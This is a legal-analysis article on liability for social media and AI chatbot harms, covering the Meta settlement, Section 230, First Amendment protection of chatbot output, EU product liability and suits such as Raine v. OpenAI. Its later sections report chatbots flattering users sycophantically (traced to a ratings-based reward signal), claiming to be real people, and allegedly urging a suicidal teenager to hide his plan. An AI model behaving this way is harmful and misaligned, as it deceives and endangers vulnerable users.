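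The order also changes the product. PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* reports that the order limits users under 18 to 90 hours a month, about three hours a day, and requires warnings and restrictions on Meta's AI chatbots. The chatbots came into the case through expert testimony that adults and adolescents could draw them into sexualised conversations. These measures apply only to children in New Mexico and have no deadline, and Meta has said it will appeal.

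Biedscheid held that Section 230 did not protect Meta because the state's claim concerned platform design. He relied partly on a Nevada decision against TikTok over addictive features and on a federal appeals court's view that TikTok's recommendations were its own expression. Massachusetts' highest court had also let a state suit over Instagram's design proceed in April, according to Law360's *Massachusetts High Court Rejects Section 230 Defense In Instagram Addiction Suit* (2026). These courts have allowed claims over the kinds of features that Gonzalez Rogers excluded, so whether a company can be held liable for its algorithm currently depends on where it is sued. The Supreme Court took up the scope of Section 230 in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023) but did not rule on it.

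### From the Ninth Circuit to the settlement

Meta asked the Ninth Circuit to rule on its Section 230 defense before any federal trial. A company can normally appeal only once a case is over, but courts make an exception for a few rulings that an appeal after trial could not correct. Meta argued that Section 230 gives it immunity from suit, a right not to stand trial at all, which it would permanently lose if the trial went ahead.

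On 10 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit dismissed the appeal. Its decision, *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2026), holds that Section 230 is a defence to liability. A company that uses it is arguing that the law permits what it did, and can make that argument on appeal after losing. The judges observed that when Congress wants to spare someone a trial, it says so, as in a public-health statute that makes certain people "immune from suit and liability". They also noted that Gonzalez Rogers had not finally decided the question. She was sceptical of the failure-to-warn theory and had let it continue "for now".

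The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether Section 230 covers infinite scroll or any other aspect of design. Its ruling still had a large practical effect, because companies that might eventually win on Section 230 must first hand over internal documents, put executives on the witness stand and risk a verdict. Meta also failed to get the next trial postponed. That trial, in a suit brought by California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey, opened in Oakland on 18 August, and Meta settled eight days later.

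Forty-seven states, the District of Columbia and three territories joined the settlement. The list in the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) omits Florida, New Mexico and Texas. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. It will pay at most $17.1 billion over ten years, a little less than the $18 billion Levy reported. Only $12 billion of this is guaranteed, according to Bansal and Hendrix's *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (2026). Meta owes the other $5 billion or so if TikTok, YouTube and Snap become bound by equivalent restrictions and comparable payments, which gives the states a strong financial reason to pursue those companies.

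The settlement, which needed the court's approval, limits users under 18 to two hours a day by default and blocks them from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either restriction. If the rivals adopt equivalent terms, the limit falls to one hour and the block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Meta must also silence notifications at night and during school hours, hide like counts, and remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. Within a year, it must be able to tell children under 13, teenagers and adults apart accurately enough to meet set thresholds.

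Gonzalez Rogers had said that Section 230 prevented individual plaintiffs from using a design claim to demand measures like the two time restrictions. Meta could still agree to them, so a settlement can go further than a judgment if the defendant fears the trial enough.

An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data, and can take concerns straight to a committee of attorneys general. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations don't otherwise bind the company. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents won't be able to judge the results.

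The settlement allows infinite scroll and keeps the personalised feed as the default, though teenagers can choose one without personalised recommendations. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta safety leader who testified at the trial, wanted Meta's obligations to depend on results, with someone other than Meta measuring how much harm young people experience. Under the current terms, Meta could comply with every time limit without making the two permitted hours any less harmful. The settlement also does not end the suits by individuals and school districts.

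A new competitor could disrupt the arrangement with the rivals if at least 5 million teenagers used it for half an hour a day over four months. But it would have to be functionally similar to the existing platforms, so teenagers who left Instagram for a chatbot would probably not count.

### Separable features and internal research

The design-defect suits relied partly on identifying separable features, such as autoplay and like counts. Focusing on a separable feature gets a design claim past Section 230. It also makes the case easier to try, because every user sees much the same feature, a witness can demonstrate it in court, and an engineer can say what the app would be like without it. A remedy is easier to write too, since a judge can order Meta to hide like counts and anyone with a teenager's account can check that it has.

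Internal research shows what the company knew. In New Mexico, the evidence included a May 2020 Meta presentation with a diagram in which fewer notifications led to fewer sessions and then less time spent. The presentation also described teenagers as "very vulnerable" because of their immature capacity for self-control. A 2022 presentation estimated that 18.3% of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed signs of problematic use. Witnesses described a 2018 internal report that called autoplay and endless scroll "addictive-like".

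Documents like these support a claim for failure to warn, and they can lead a jury to award punitive damages. They matter most in a deception case, where the state can compare what the company told the public with what its researchers told their managers. A deception claim doesn't require a separable feature, so New Mexico's jury could penalise Meta without deciding which part of Instagram was defective.

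This second kind of proof should transfer to AI developers more easily than the first. A company that tests its models for sycophancy will have records of the results, whereas sycophancy is not a component an engineer can switch off. But a company that never studied a risk will have no such records to show a jury, and these verdicts give other companies a reason to study less or write less down.

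### The dispute over causation

Few people dispute that adolescent mental health has worsened. In New Mexico, the proportion of young people with major depressive episodes more than doubled between 2013–14 and 2022–23. People disagree about how much of the decline social media caused, how much of that Meta is responsible for, and whether the harm came from design features or posts.

New Mexico's strongest numbers came from Zachary Ward, a health science expert who analysed a 2023 state survey of pupils. He estimated that 21% of the 11- to 17-year-olds with at least one mental health concern would not have had it without social media. That group is one in ten of all children that age, which implies that nearly half had some concern. Ward adjusted only for the other influences that the survey had recorded. A survey taken at one time also can't easily show whether social media use causes mental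 health concerns or results from them.

The psychologist Jean Twenge testified that most studies following adolescents over time find that social media use leads to depression, and that people who cut down or quit in experiments become less lonely and depressed. But participants in these experiments know they have cut back, which can affect how they say they feel. Three experts for Meta said the research does not definitively establish that social media harms mental health. A National Academies report in evidence listed other proposed explanations for the decline in adolescent mental health, including poverty, isolation and gun violence.

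Biedscheid thought the test set by Meta's experts was too restrictive and preferred to weigh all the evidence together. New Mexico law allowed this because a cause "need not be the only explanation" for the harm, as long as it is a significant link to that harm. Meta also could not avoid liability by pointing to its competitors, although American teenagers use YouTube and TikTok more than Instagram. On this point he relied on a California case in which makers of lead paint were each liable for a hazard they had created together, and on educators who said that Instagram caused more trouble in their schools than other apps.

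His conclusion that social media contributes to the crisis is reasonable on this evidence, but the evidence about the role of design is much weaker. Ward's analysis measured exposure to social media as a whole, and an experiment in which people quit an app removes the posts along with the scrolling. Neither can show how much harm would remain if the feed had an end. Yet the legal theory depends on separating harm caused by design from harm caused by content, and the K.G.M. jurors had to do this themselves when the court told them to disregard content. Kuhl found substantial evidence that K.G.M. "was harmed by the design features of Instagram, regardless of any content", according to OpenClassActions' *Meta, YouTube Denied New Trial After $6M Addiction Verdict* (2026).

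Population figures are also more useful to a state than to an individual, because a state suing over a public nuisance seeks a remedy for the whole population. An individual plaintiff must show that her own claim is more likely than not to be true, and on Ward's estimate about four in five of the affected children would have had a mental health concern anyway. Someone in K.G.M.'s position therefore has to use her own history to persuade a jury either that she would not otherwise have had such a concern or that the platforms made an existing illness worse.

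## Whether a chatbot is a product and its output protected speech

The jurors in K.G.M. had to judge Meta's design while ignoring other people's posts. In a suit over a chatbot, the defendant's own model generated the words at issue, which badly weakens Section 230 as a defence. This may strengthen the First Amendment defence, since a company that can't attribute the words to others may claim them as its own expression. It also complicates the question of what counts as a product, because the harm comes largely from language, and courts have long refused to treat words as products.

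### Section 230 and words a model writes

Section 230's protection covers only information "provided by another information content provider". The statute defines such a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A company that is even partly responsible for a chatbot's reply can therefore lose the protection, regardless of what the user contributed.

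Reason identifies the chatbot itself as the information content provider, which weighs against Section 230 protection because nobody else provided the reply. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same during the Supreme Court argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, according to GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*, but remarks at oral argument are not binding.

An AI company could answer that its model only recombines what other people wrote. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* anticipates this "remix" defense and argues that it should fail if the plaintiff can prove that the false statement did not exist before the chatbot produced it. That reasoning covers an invented accusation, but it helps a plaintiff less when a model repeats dangerous medical advice almost word for word from a website, because someone else did provide that information.

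The company could also argue that the content originated in the user's prompt. Courts ask whether a service materially contributed to what made the content unlawful or merely supplied a neutral tool, and *Generative AI and Section 230* (Cistulli, 2025) considers how both tests apply to AI. They are hard to apply to sycophancy. If a man tells a chatbot that his neighbours are spying on him and it agrees, the idea was his, but the model's agreement does the damage, so the better view is that the model contributed the harmful part.

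No American court appears to have decided the point for a chatbot's replies. Stan wrote in June 2026 that courts had rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots, but in August Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) still described its application to generative AI features as "an issue of first impression". These rulings come closest:

| Case | What the AI allegedly did | What happened to Section 230 |
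|---|---|---|
| *Forrest v. Meta* (2024) | Combined and optimised material for fraudulent advertisements | Meta's defence failed at an early stage |
| *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024) | Moderated users' posts | X kept its protection |
| *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025) | Made false statements about a man | The court applied ordinary defamation law |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) | Formed a harmful relationship with a 14-year-old | Character.AI did not raise it |
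| *Bouck v. Meta* (2026) | Wrote text and made images for fraudulent advertisements | Meta's defence failed at an early stage |
| *Suddeth v. Meta* (2026) | Showed fraudulent advertisements to likely victims | Meta kept its protection |
| *Starbuck v. Google* (2026) | Falsely accused a man of sexual assault | The court applied ordinary defamation law |

*Bouck* contains the most useful reasoning. Investors who had lost money on Chinese penny stocks alleged that Meta's AI tools had generated some of the false statements that drew them in. Meta replied that its tools were neutral and that the scammers had supplied everything offensive. Judge Richard Seeborg disagreed. Under his ruling, Section 230 lets a service "structure the information provided by users" but not "create the information itself" (quoted in Tushnet 2026, *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*).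 On the same day, Seeborg ruled for Meta in *Suddeth*, where the plaintiffs blamed its targeting of advertisements. He called their claim "nothing more than an averment of facilitation" (quoted in Bloomberg Government, *Meta Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities Fraud Risk*).

The two rulings suggest that the protection does not cover text that the company's model writes. If so, a chatbot is an easier case than an advertising tool, because no advertiser is involved in its replies. But one trial judge made both rulings, on allegations that had not yet been proved. Goldman (2026) reports in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* that the court later dismissed *Bouck* because federal securities law displaced the claims.

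Chatbot companies have mostly avoided the question. One observer told Fortune (2025) that Character.AI's decision not to raise Section 230 was "kind of a recognition" that the defence is probably invalid. In *Walters*, OpenAI won without needing it. According to Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), the Georgia court found that ChatGPT's warnings meant no reasonable person would take the output as stating actual facts, and that OpenAI's work on reducing errors showed it hadn't been negligent. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, got further than Walters did when he sued Google over its Bard chatbot. Claims Journal (2026) reports that in July 2026 a Delaware judge let his case proceed on ordinary defamation precedents and put off the "novel issues".

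Three Tennessee teenagers have sued xAI, alleging that Grok turned photographs of them into sexual images, and their suit may force a decision. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, expects the case to test how far Section 230 extends. It would test the argument from prompts on facts that favour xAI, because a user supplied both the photograph and the request. Congress could also settle the matter, but Senator Josh Hawley's 2023 bill to exclude generative AI from Section 230 has not become law.

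### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The leading American decision on chatbot liability is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months in intense conversations on Character.AI, mostly with a chatbot playing a character from *Game of Thrones*. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, so she assumed that Garcia's allegations were true and considered only whether they could support a legal claim.

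The defendants relied mainly on the First Amendment, arguing that Character.AI's users have a right, as listeners, to receive its words. Goldman explains in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that this argument appealed to them because a company that never claims to be the publisher can still deny being one if someone sues it for defamation.

Conway agreed that the companies could invoke their users' rights. She compared them to a beer seller that the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a law on behalf of the young men the law barred it from serving. But the companies also had to show that the chatbot's output was speech. They had compared it to video game characters and social media conversations, which the First Amendment protects, but hadn't explained how the output was similar in the relevant way.

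Conway then turned to a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett about content moderation. Barrett first considered an algorithm that carries out a company's decision to exclude some message. She contrasted this with a second case, in which the company asks a language model to remove "hateful" posts and leaves it to work out what that means. In that case, it isn't clear that any person has chosen what to express. Conway thought Character.AI was more like the second case, and said she was "not prepared to hold" that its output was speech "at this stage". She left open whether chatbots' words are protected, and the defendants could have raised the argument again once there was evidence.

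On product liability, she held that Character.AI was a product as far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged defects included the characters' human mannerisms and the lack of age checks or any way to report a problem or exclude indecent content. She drew on a Florida case in which the court treated Lyft's app as a product after it allegedly distracted a driver.

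Garcia alleged that the company programmed its characters to stutter and to say things like "Uhm", and Conway counted these mannerisms as a design choice even though they consist of words. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's general tendency to flatter could be a design choice, even if each flattering sentence is an expression. A plaintiff would then have to present flattery as a pattern across many conversations instead of quoting the worst reply.

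Conway also allowed a negligence claim, reasoning that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing Character.AI and could control that risk. She let Garcia pursue a claim for failure to warn, and another for deceptive practices because many characters allegedly insisted that they were real people.

In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. Conway therefore never returned to the speech question, and no appeals court reviewed her ruling on products. Her order has persuaded many lawyers that such suits are worth bringing, but other courts don't have to follow it.

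### The dispute over speech

Goldman thinks Conway was plainly wrong to doubt that chatbot output is speech, since speech is stringing words together. He thinks she could reasonably have asked who the speaker was, but not whether there was speech. He also faults her for ignoring *Angelilli v. Activision*, in which an Illinois court rejected claims that Roblox had addicted its users. That court thought "addictive" was just another way of saying that the game's interactive features were engaging. FIRE, a free-speech group, argues that Conway departed from a long tradition of extending the First Amendment to new technology, and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) criticises the ruling on similar grounds.

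*Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), by Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson, makes the fullest scholarly case for protection. They accept that a model has no rights, but argue that its developer expresses views through the choices it makes in training and that readers have an interest in receiving what the model produces. The Supreme Court has long protected Americans' right to receive material from foreign senders who may have no First Amendment rights. If the government could freely restrict what chatbots produce, it could ban output that criticises the president.

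Peter Salib argues the opposite in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). A developer doesn't know what its model will write and usually doesn't want to communicate it, so the output isn't the developer's message. It isn't the user's either, since the user asked because he didn't already know the answer. Salib thinks listeners' rights can't justify protecting the output if nobody was speaking. He worries that full protection would make dangerous models very hard to regulate.

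Salib's argument is more convincing for some model behaviour than for the rest. If a company trains its model not to endorse political candidates, the model's refusal carries out the company's decision, and it is hard to see why the First Amendment shouldn't apply. If a model has become sycophantic because users rewarded agreement, the company may never have decided anything. Alignment failures therefore have a weaker claim to protection than intended behaviour. A company that calls its chatbot's flattery an accident weakens its free-speech defence, but calling it deliberate helps the plaintiff prove fault.

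Companies may also struggle to combine the First Amendment with Section 230. To use Section 230, a company must show that the words came from someone else, whereas its own right to speak covers only its own words. The sequel to Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* doubts that courts will give First Amendment protection to whatever loses Section 230 protection. It cites an August 2026 order in which Judge Edward Davila refused to block California's restrictions on addictive feeds for minors.

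Courts have had other chances since *Garcia* to decide how the First Amendment applies to AI output. In September 2026, a federal judge in Minnesota refused to suspend a state law against AI "nudification" while xAI challenges it. Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law* reports that he based the decision on the balance of harms and left the constitutional claims for later. OpenAI is also defending three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. One plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack and argues that the First Amendment doesn't shield OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports OpenAI's response that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT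 isn't a product.

Some cases could continue even if a court found that a chatbot's output is speech. The First Amendment doesn't protect fraud, and it allows defamation suits within limits. It also has little to do with AI agents that act on other people's computers, because the commands they type, though text, are no more protected than a burglar's use of a door code.

### Product status in courts and statutes

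American courts generally decide claim by claim whether software is a product. Johnson (2025), in *From Dolls to Downloads*, welcomes the growing number of judges who allow product liability claims against apps. She compares digital services with the mass-produced goods of the last century. Buyers couldn't inspect those goods for danger, and makers could spread the cost of injuries through the price. She cautions that most of these rulings only let a claim go ahead and don't hold anyone liable for a defective product.

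Goldman objects that the line between an app and the expression in it is "illusory", because nobody can describe a defect in an app without describing what the app does. This objection is much stronger for chatbots than for social media, because changing how a model responds to despair changes what it writes. But Goldman would exclude everything intangible from product liability, which would also protect the maker of faulty navigation software. The Lyft ruling shows that courts can at least handle the easy cases.

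The European Union has settled much of this by statute. Its new Product Liability Directive, which replaces one from 1985, lists software as a product. According to its preamble, this includes AI systems and applies whether people install the software or use it through the cloud. Liability is strict, so an injured person need only prove that a defect in the product caused the damage. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to adopt it into national law. Existing versions of ChatGPT stay under the old rules unless OpenAI modifies them so substantially that the law treats them as new products.

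The directive also makes defects easier to prove. If a teenager's parents sue a chatbot developer in a German court and present enough evidence to make their claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as safety tests and conversation records. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets. American plaintiffs already have broad rights to a defendant's documents, but in much of Europe the disclosure rule is a considerable change.

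The court must presume that the product was defective if the developer fails to disclose the evidence, or if the parents show either an obvious malfunction in ordinary use or a breach of mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. If a defect is established and typically causes this kind of damage, the court also presumes that it caused the damage.

A further presumption seems particularly suited to AI. If the parents still face excessive difficulties after disclosure because the technology is so complex, they need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the harm, is likely, and the court will presume it. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions, but to do so it may have to explain behaviour that its own engineers don't understand.

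The directive's preamble still distinguishes software from information, which it states is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice applied a similar principle to an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A reader was injured, but the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer could argue that the same applies to a chatbot's bad advice. The counterargument is that a chatbot, unlike a newspaper, works by generating the advice itself. The preamble supports this counterargument because it states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm the behaviour causes. No court has yet had to choose between the two arguments.

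The directive also limits who can claim, and for what. It covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, so a user could qualify if a chatbot reinforced their delusions. Only natural persons can claim, so a company would have to rely on other law if an AI agent broke into its systems. Losing money because an agent falsely reported finishing a job isn't enough for a claim, and damage to data counts only if the data isn't used professionally.

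Britain has not followed. Its Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 lets ministers write product safety rules, but defines a product as a "tangible item". People seeking compensation for a defective product use the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which covers "goods" and electricity. A chatbot built into a toy could plausibly count as part of the toy, but one opened in a web browser fits neither act well. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, began reviewing the 1987 act in 2025, partly because of AI. For now, someone harmed by a chatbot in Britain would probably have to prove negligence.

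In the United States, the AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products under federal law, so courts would no longer have to decide whether they are. Developers could be sued for careless design, inadequate warnings, breaking an express promise about the product, or supplying it in an unreasonably dangerous condition. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* links the bill to the families then suing chatbot companies. The bill has not become law. If it did, defendants could still raise the First Amendment, because a statute can't reduce constitutional protection.

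### The manufacturer of a shared model

If a small clinic puts its name on a counselling bot that uses a frontier developer's model, and the bot encourages a patient's delusions, either the clinic or the developer could count as the manufacturer.

*Garcia* contains the most detailed American treatment of component suppliers' liability for a chatbot, because Google hadn't released Character.AI itself. Under Florida law, a company that supplies a component is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the company took a substantial part in integrating the component into the finished product and the integration made the product defective. Garcia alleged that the underlying model began at Google and that Google had contributed technology and specialised computing. Judge Conway held that these allegations were enough for the claim to proceed.

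Goldman worries that any developer that lets others build on its model could now be strictly liable for whatever they make. Developers might respond by offering only their own products, which would concentrate the industry further. The order is narrower than that. Conway contrasted Google's alleged role with that of a firm that had designed seats with a carmaker but hadn't substantially participated in integrating them into the car. A developer that sells the same access to every customer looks more like the seat maker than like Google. It could still be liable for a defect in the model itself, such as sycophancy that comes from training.

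The EU directive divides responsibility similarly but more clearly. The clinic is a manufacturer because it presents the bot as its own. The model's developer is also liable if its component was defective and made the bot defective, and the patient can claim the full amount from either. The developer is not liable if the defect came from the clinic's design or instructions, for example if the clinic had told the model never to contradict patients. Under the AI LEAD Act, the developer would normally be liable, but a company that substantially modified the developer's system or intentionally misused it could be liable as if it were the developer.

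Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't make anyone liable by itself, since defendants can still dispute causation, foreseeability and each other's share of the blame.

Downloadable models are harder to classify. Conway held that Google would not have supplied a component if Character.AI had only used technology similar to what Google had made public. That holding would probably protect a company that publishes research on how to build a model, but it is much less clear that it protects a company that publishes the weights, because anyone who builds an app on them is using the actual component.

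The EU directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a business builds such software into its own product, the business, not the original developers, is liable for the resulting defects. A university that releases a model for research should therefore be safe from liability. A large company that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid services may be acting commercially. Some licences for downloadable models also restrict use too heavily to count as open source.

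Under the directive, someone who downloads a model and strips out its safeguards may become the manufacturer of the altered version, because a substantial modification outside the original developer's control shifts responsibility to whoever made it. The original developer would remain exposed to liability for defects that were there from the start. In the United States, a White House policy framework would protect developers more. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* quotes the framework's recommendation that states not hold developers liable for "third parties' unlawful use of their models". That wording covers a criminal's misuse of a downloaded model, but it doesn't obviously cover harm to a lawful user from a tendency the model acquired in the developer's own training. That user may still recover nothing if the only business between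 them and the developer is a small app company with no money or insurance.

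## Proving that a model's behaviour is a design defect

If a court accepts that a chatbot is a product and that free speech law doesn't protect its replies, the plaintiff still has to prove that the design was defective and that the defect caused the harm. Courts learned to judge such claims in cases about cars and power tools, whose engineers could say what each part was for. But nobody at OpenAI specified how ChatGPT would talk to Adam Raine. Courts can still handle this better than one might expect, because they mostly compare a product with a safer version of itself, and AI developers constantly make new versions and measure the differences.

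### The two defect tests

Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary person would expect when used in a foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. The jury considers how likely and serious the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, what that design would have cost, and what users would have lost.

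Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), California has let plaintiffs use either the consumer-expectations test or the risk-benefit test. Under the risk-benefit test, once plaintiffs show that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Many other states follow the Third Restatement, which requires the plaintiff to identify a "reasonable alternative design" that would have reduced the danger. A Texas statute imposes a similar requirement, while Florida's Supreme Court rejected the Restatement's approach in 2015. The best-known chatbot suits are in California and Florida, where the law is unusually favourable to plaintiffs. But some of the people whose families sued in California lived elsewhere, including Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old Texan. If OpenAI persuades the judge to apply the law of the user's home state, those cases become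 harder to win.

In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), California's Supreme Court limited the consumer-expectations test to dangers that people can judge from everyday experience. Jurors can decide without an expert that a car shouldn't explode at a stoplight, but they need one to explain how a wheel assembly should behave in a particular crash. A model's worst replies seem to meet the test easily, since nobody expects a homework helper to encourage a suicidal boy or offer to draft a suicide note. Sycophancy is more likely to require an expert, because people expect software to be friendly, many like being agreed with, and it takes some expertise to say when agreement becomes dangerous.

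### Raine v. OpenAI

Edelson PC's *Raine v. OpenAI* (August 2025), the complaint filed by Adam's parents, claims defective design and failure to warn under both strict liability and negligence. It blames five features of GPT-4o, the model Adam used: a memory that stored intimate details, human-like mannerisms, "heightened sycophancy", a tendency to prolong conversations, and round-the-clock availability.

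Of these features, constant availability is a weak candidate for a defect, because any website has it. Memory resembles the separable features in the social media cases, since an engineer can turn it off and see what changes. Sycophancy and human-like warmth affect every reply, so nobody can remove them without changing the model or correcting what it writes.

Sycophancy doesn't explain everything in the complaint either. When Adam wrote that he wanted someone to discover his plan and stop him, ChatGPT allegedly urged him to keep it hidden, which went against what he had just said he wanted. That reply fits better with the allegation that the chatbot displaced his family by presenting itself as the only one who understood him.

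On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post about people in crisis that ChatGPT's safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable in long ones, as parts of the model's safety training degraded. This helps the Raines with both their design and warning claims, because Adam had exchanged thousands of messages with ChatGPT over several months and OpenAI could have told users about the weakness earlier.

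According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI's systems also flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, and ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in its replies. The alleged defect is therefore partly that OpenAI built a system to detect danger but didn't make its warnings trigger any response. In an amended complaint in October 2025, the Raines alleged that OpenAI had also relaxed its written rules for the model, first telling it not to end conversations about self-harm and later taking suicide off its list of prohibited topics. Plaintiffs can present a written rule as a design choice much more easily than a tendency that emerged in training.

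OpenAI answered in November 2025. It called the death a tragedy but denied causing it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), and said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. The company also blamed his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Adam Raine*. It based this on the claim that he broke the terms of use and disguised his intentions to get around the safety filters, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*.

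The misuse defence looks weak. In California, misuse defeats a product claim only if it was so extraordinary that the maker couldn't have foreseen it, and OpenAI had built a system to detect this kind of conversation. The Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was faulting Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025). Evidence that Adam worked around the filters could still reduce the damages, because California juries can divide the blame. The 100 referrals could hurt either side, because they show that the safeguard often worked but that the conversation continued afterwards.

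### The coordinated California cases

On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy grouped twelve suits as proceeding No. 5431, the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) records that OpenAI supported grouping them and that the Raines, whose case was the oldest, opposed it. The order paused every case, including any arguments about whether the complaints were legally sufficient, until a coordinating judge took over.

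The families' lawyers had asked for coordination, arguing that the suits involved the same product and even the same version. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes their breakdown of the first eight suits. Five concern deaths, of people aged 16 to 48. Only two concern minors, so a design code for children would not have helped in the other six. Four include claims of negligence per se, which treats breaking a safety law as proof of carelessness. A plaintiff making this claim does not have to argue over alternative designs, but must find a law that the company broke.

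At a hearing in July, lawyers said the proceeding could grow from about two dozen suits to 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counted 33 on 1 December, all before Judge Ethan Schulman. OpenAI maintains that ChatGPT is a service, so the threshold dispute is still open. As of early December, there appears to be no ruling on whether ChatGPT's design was defective and no date for a first trial.

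A separate federal case concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself. In April, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss it or pause it for the state proceeding, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He decided only that the cases didn't overlap enough and did not rule on their merits.

### What made GPT-4o sycophantic

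The best public evidence about how a model becomes sycophantic comes from OpenAI. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, and within days users were posting examples of ChatGPT praising absurd business plans and supporting people who had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI first changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that precede every conversation, and then began restoring the previous version of the model on 28 April.

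OpenAI explained the cause in two blog posts. Late in training, a model writes many replies, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to favour agreeable answers. OpenAI concluded that this signal had weakened the main one, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory may have made the problem worse in some conversations.

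OpenAI's standard tests of the update had produced good results, and so had a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly "off", but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It later said it would treat sycophancy as a reason to block a release.

OpenAI's posts about its GPT-4o update would give a plaintiff strong evidence of a design defect. They identify the design choice, the missing test and an internal warning, and OpenAI already had a safer alternative in the previous version. But Adam Raine died on 11 April, two weeks before the update. The previous version belonged to the same GPT-4o line that his parents say was defective, so comparing the two versions proves only that the update was worse.

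The episode also answers an objection in National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The commentary quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on how opaque these systems are, and suggests that standard arguments about alternative designs may not fit when no particular piece of programming produced a reply. Nobody can trace one sentence to one line of code, but OpenAI only had to compare two versions of the model to discover that a change in training had made it more sycophantic.

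### What could count as an alternative design

An earlier version of the model is the simplest alternative design, but it helps only plaintiffs whose harm followed an update. Other plaintiffs need a design that was safer than the earlier version the company went back to.

Training the model differently addresses the cause more directly. A plaintiff could point to a model trained without the ratings signal, or to a competitor's model. In the Oxford experiment, for instance, the Claude models responded to scattered signs of distress far better than the other developers' models. A defendant will reply that those Claude models came out after the harm, and that nobody knew how to train a model that way at the time.

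Courts usually exclude evidence that a company fixed a product after an accident, so that companies aren't discouraged from improving their products. The California Supreme Court decided in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that this rule doesn't apply to strict liability claims. The San Francisco jurors could hear about OpenAI's later improvements as proof of a defect. A federal jury could hear about them only for narrower purposes, such as showing that a safer design was feasible if OpenAI denied it.

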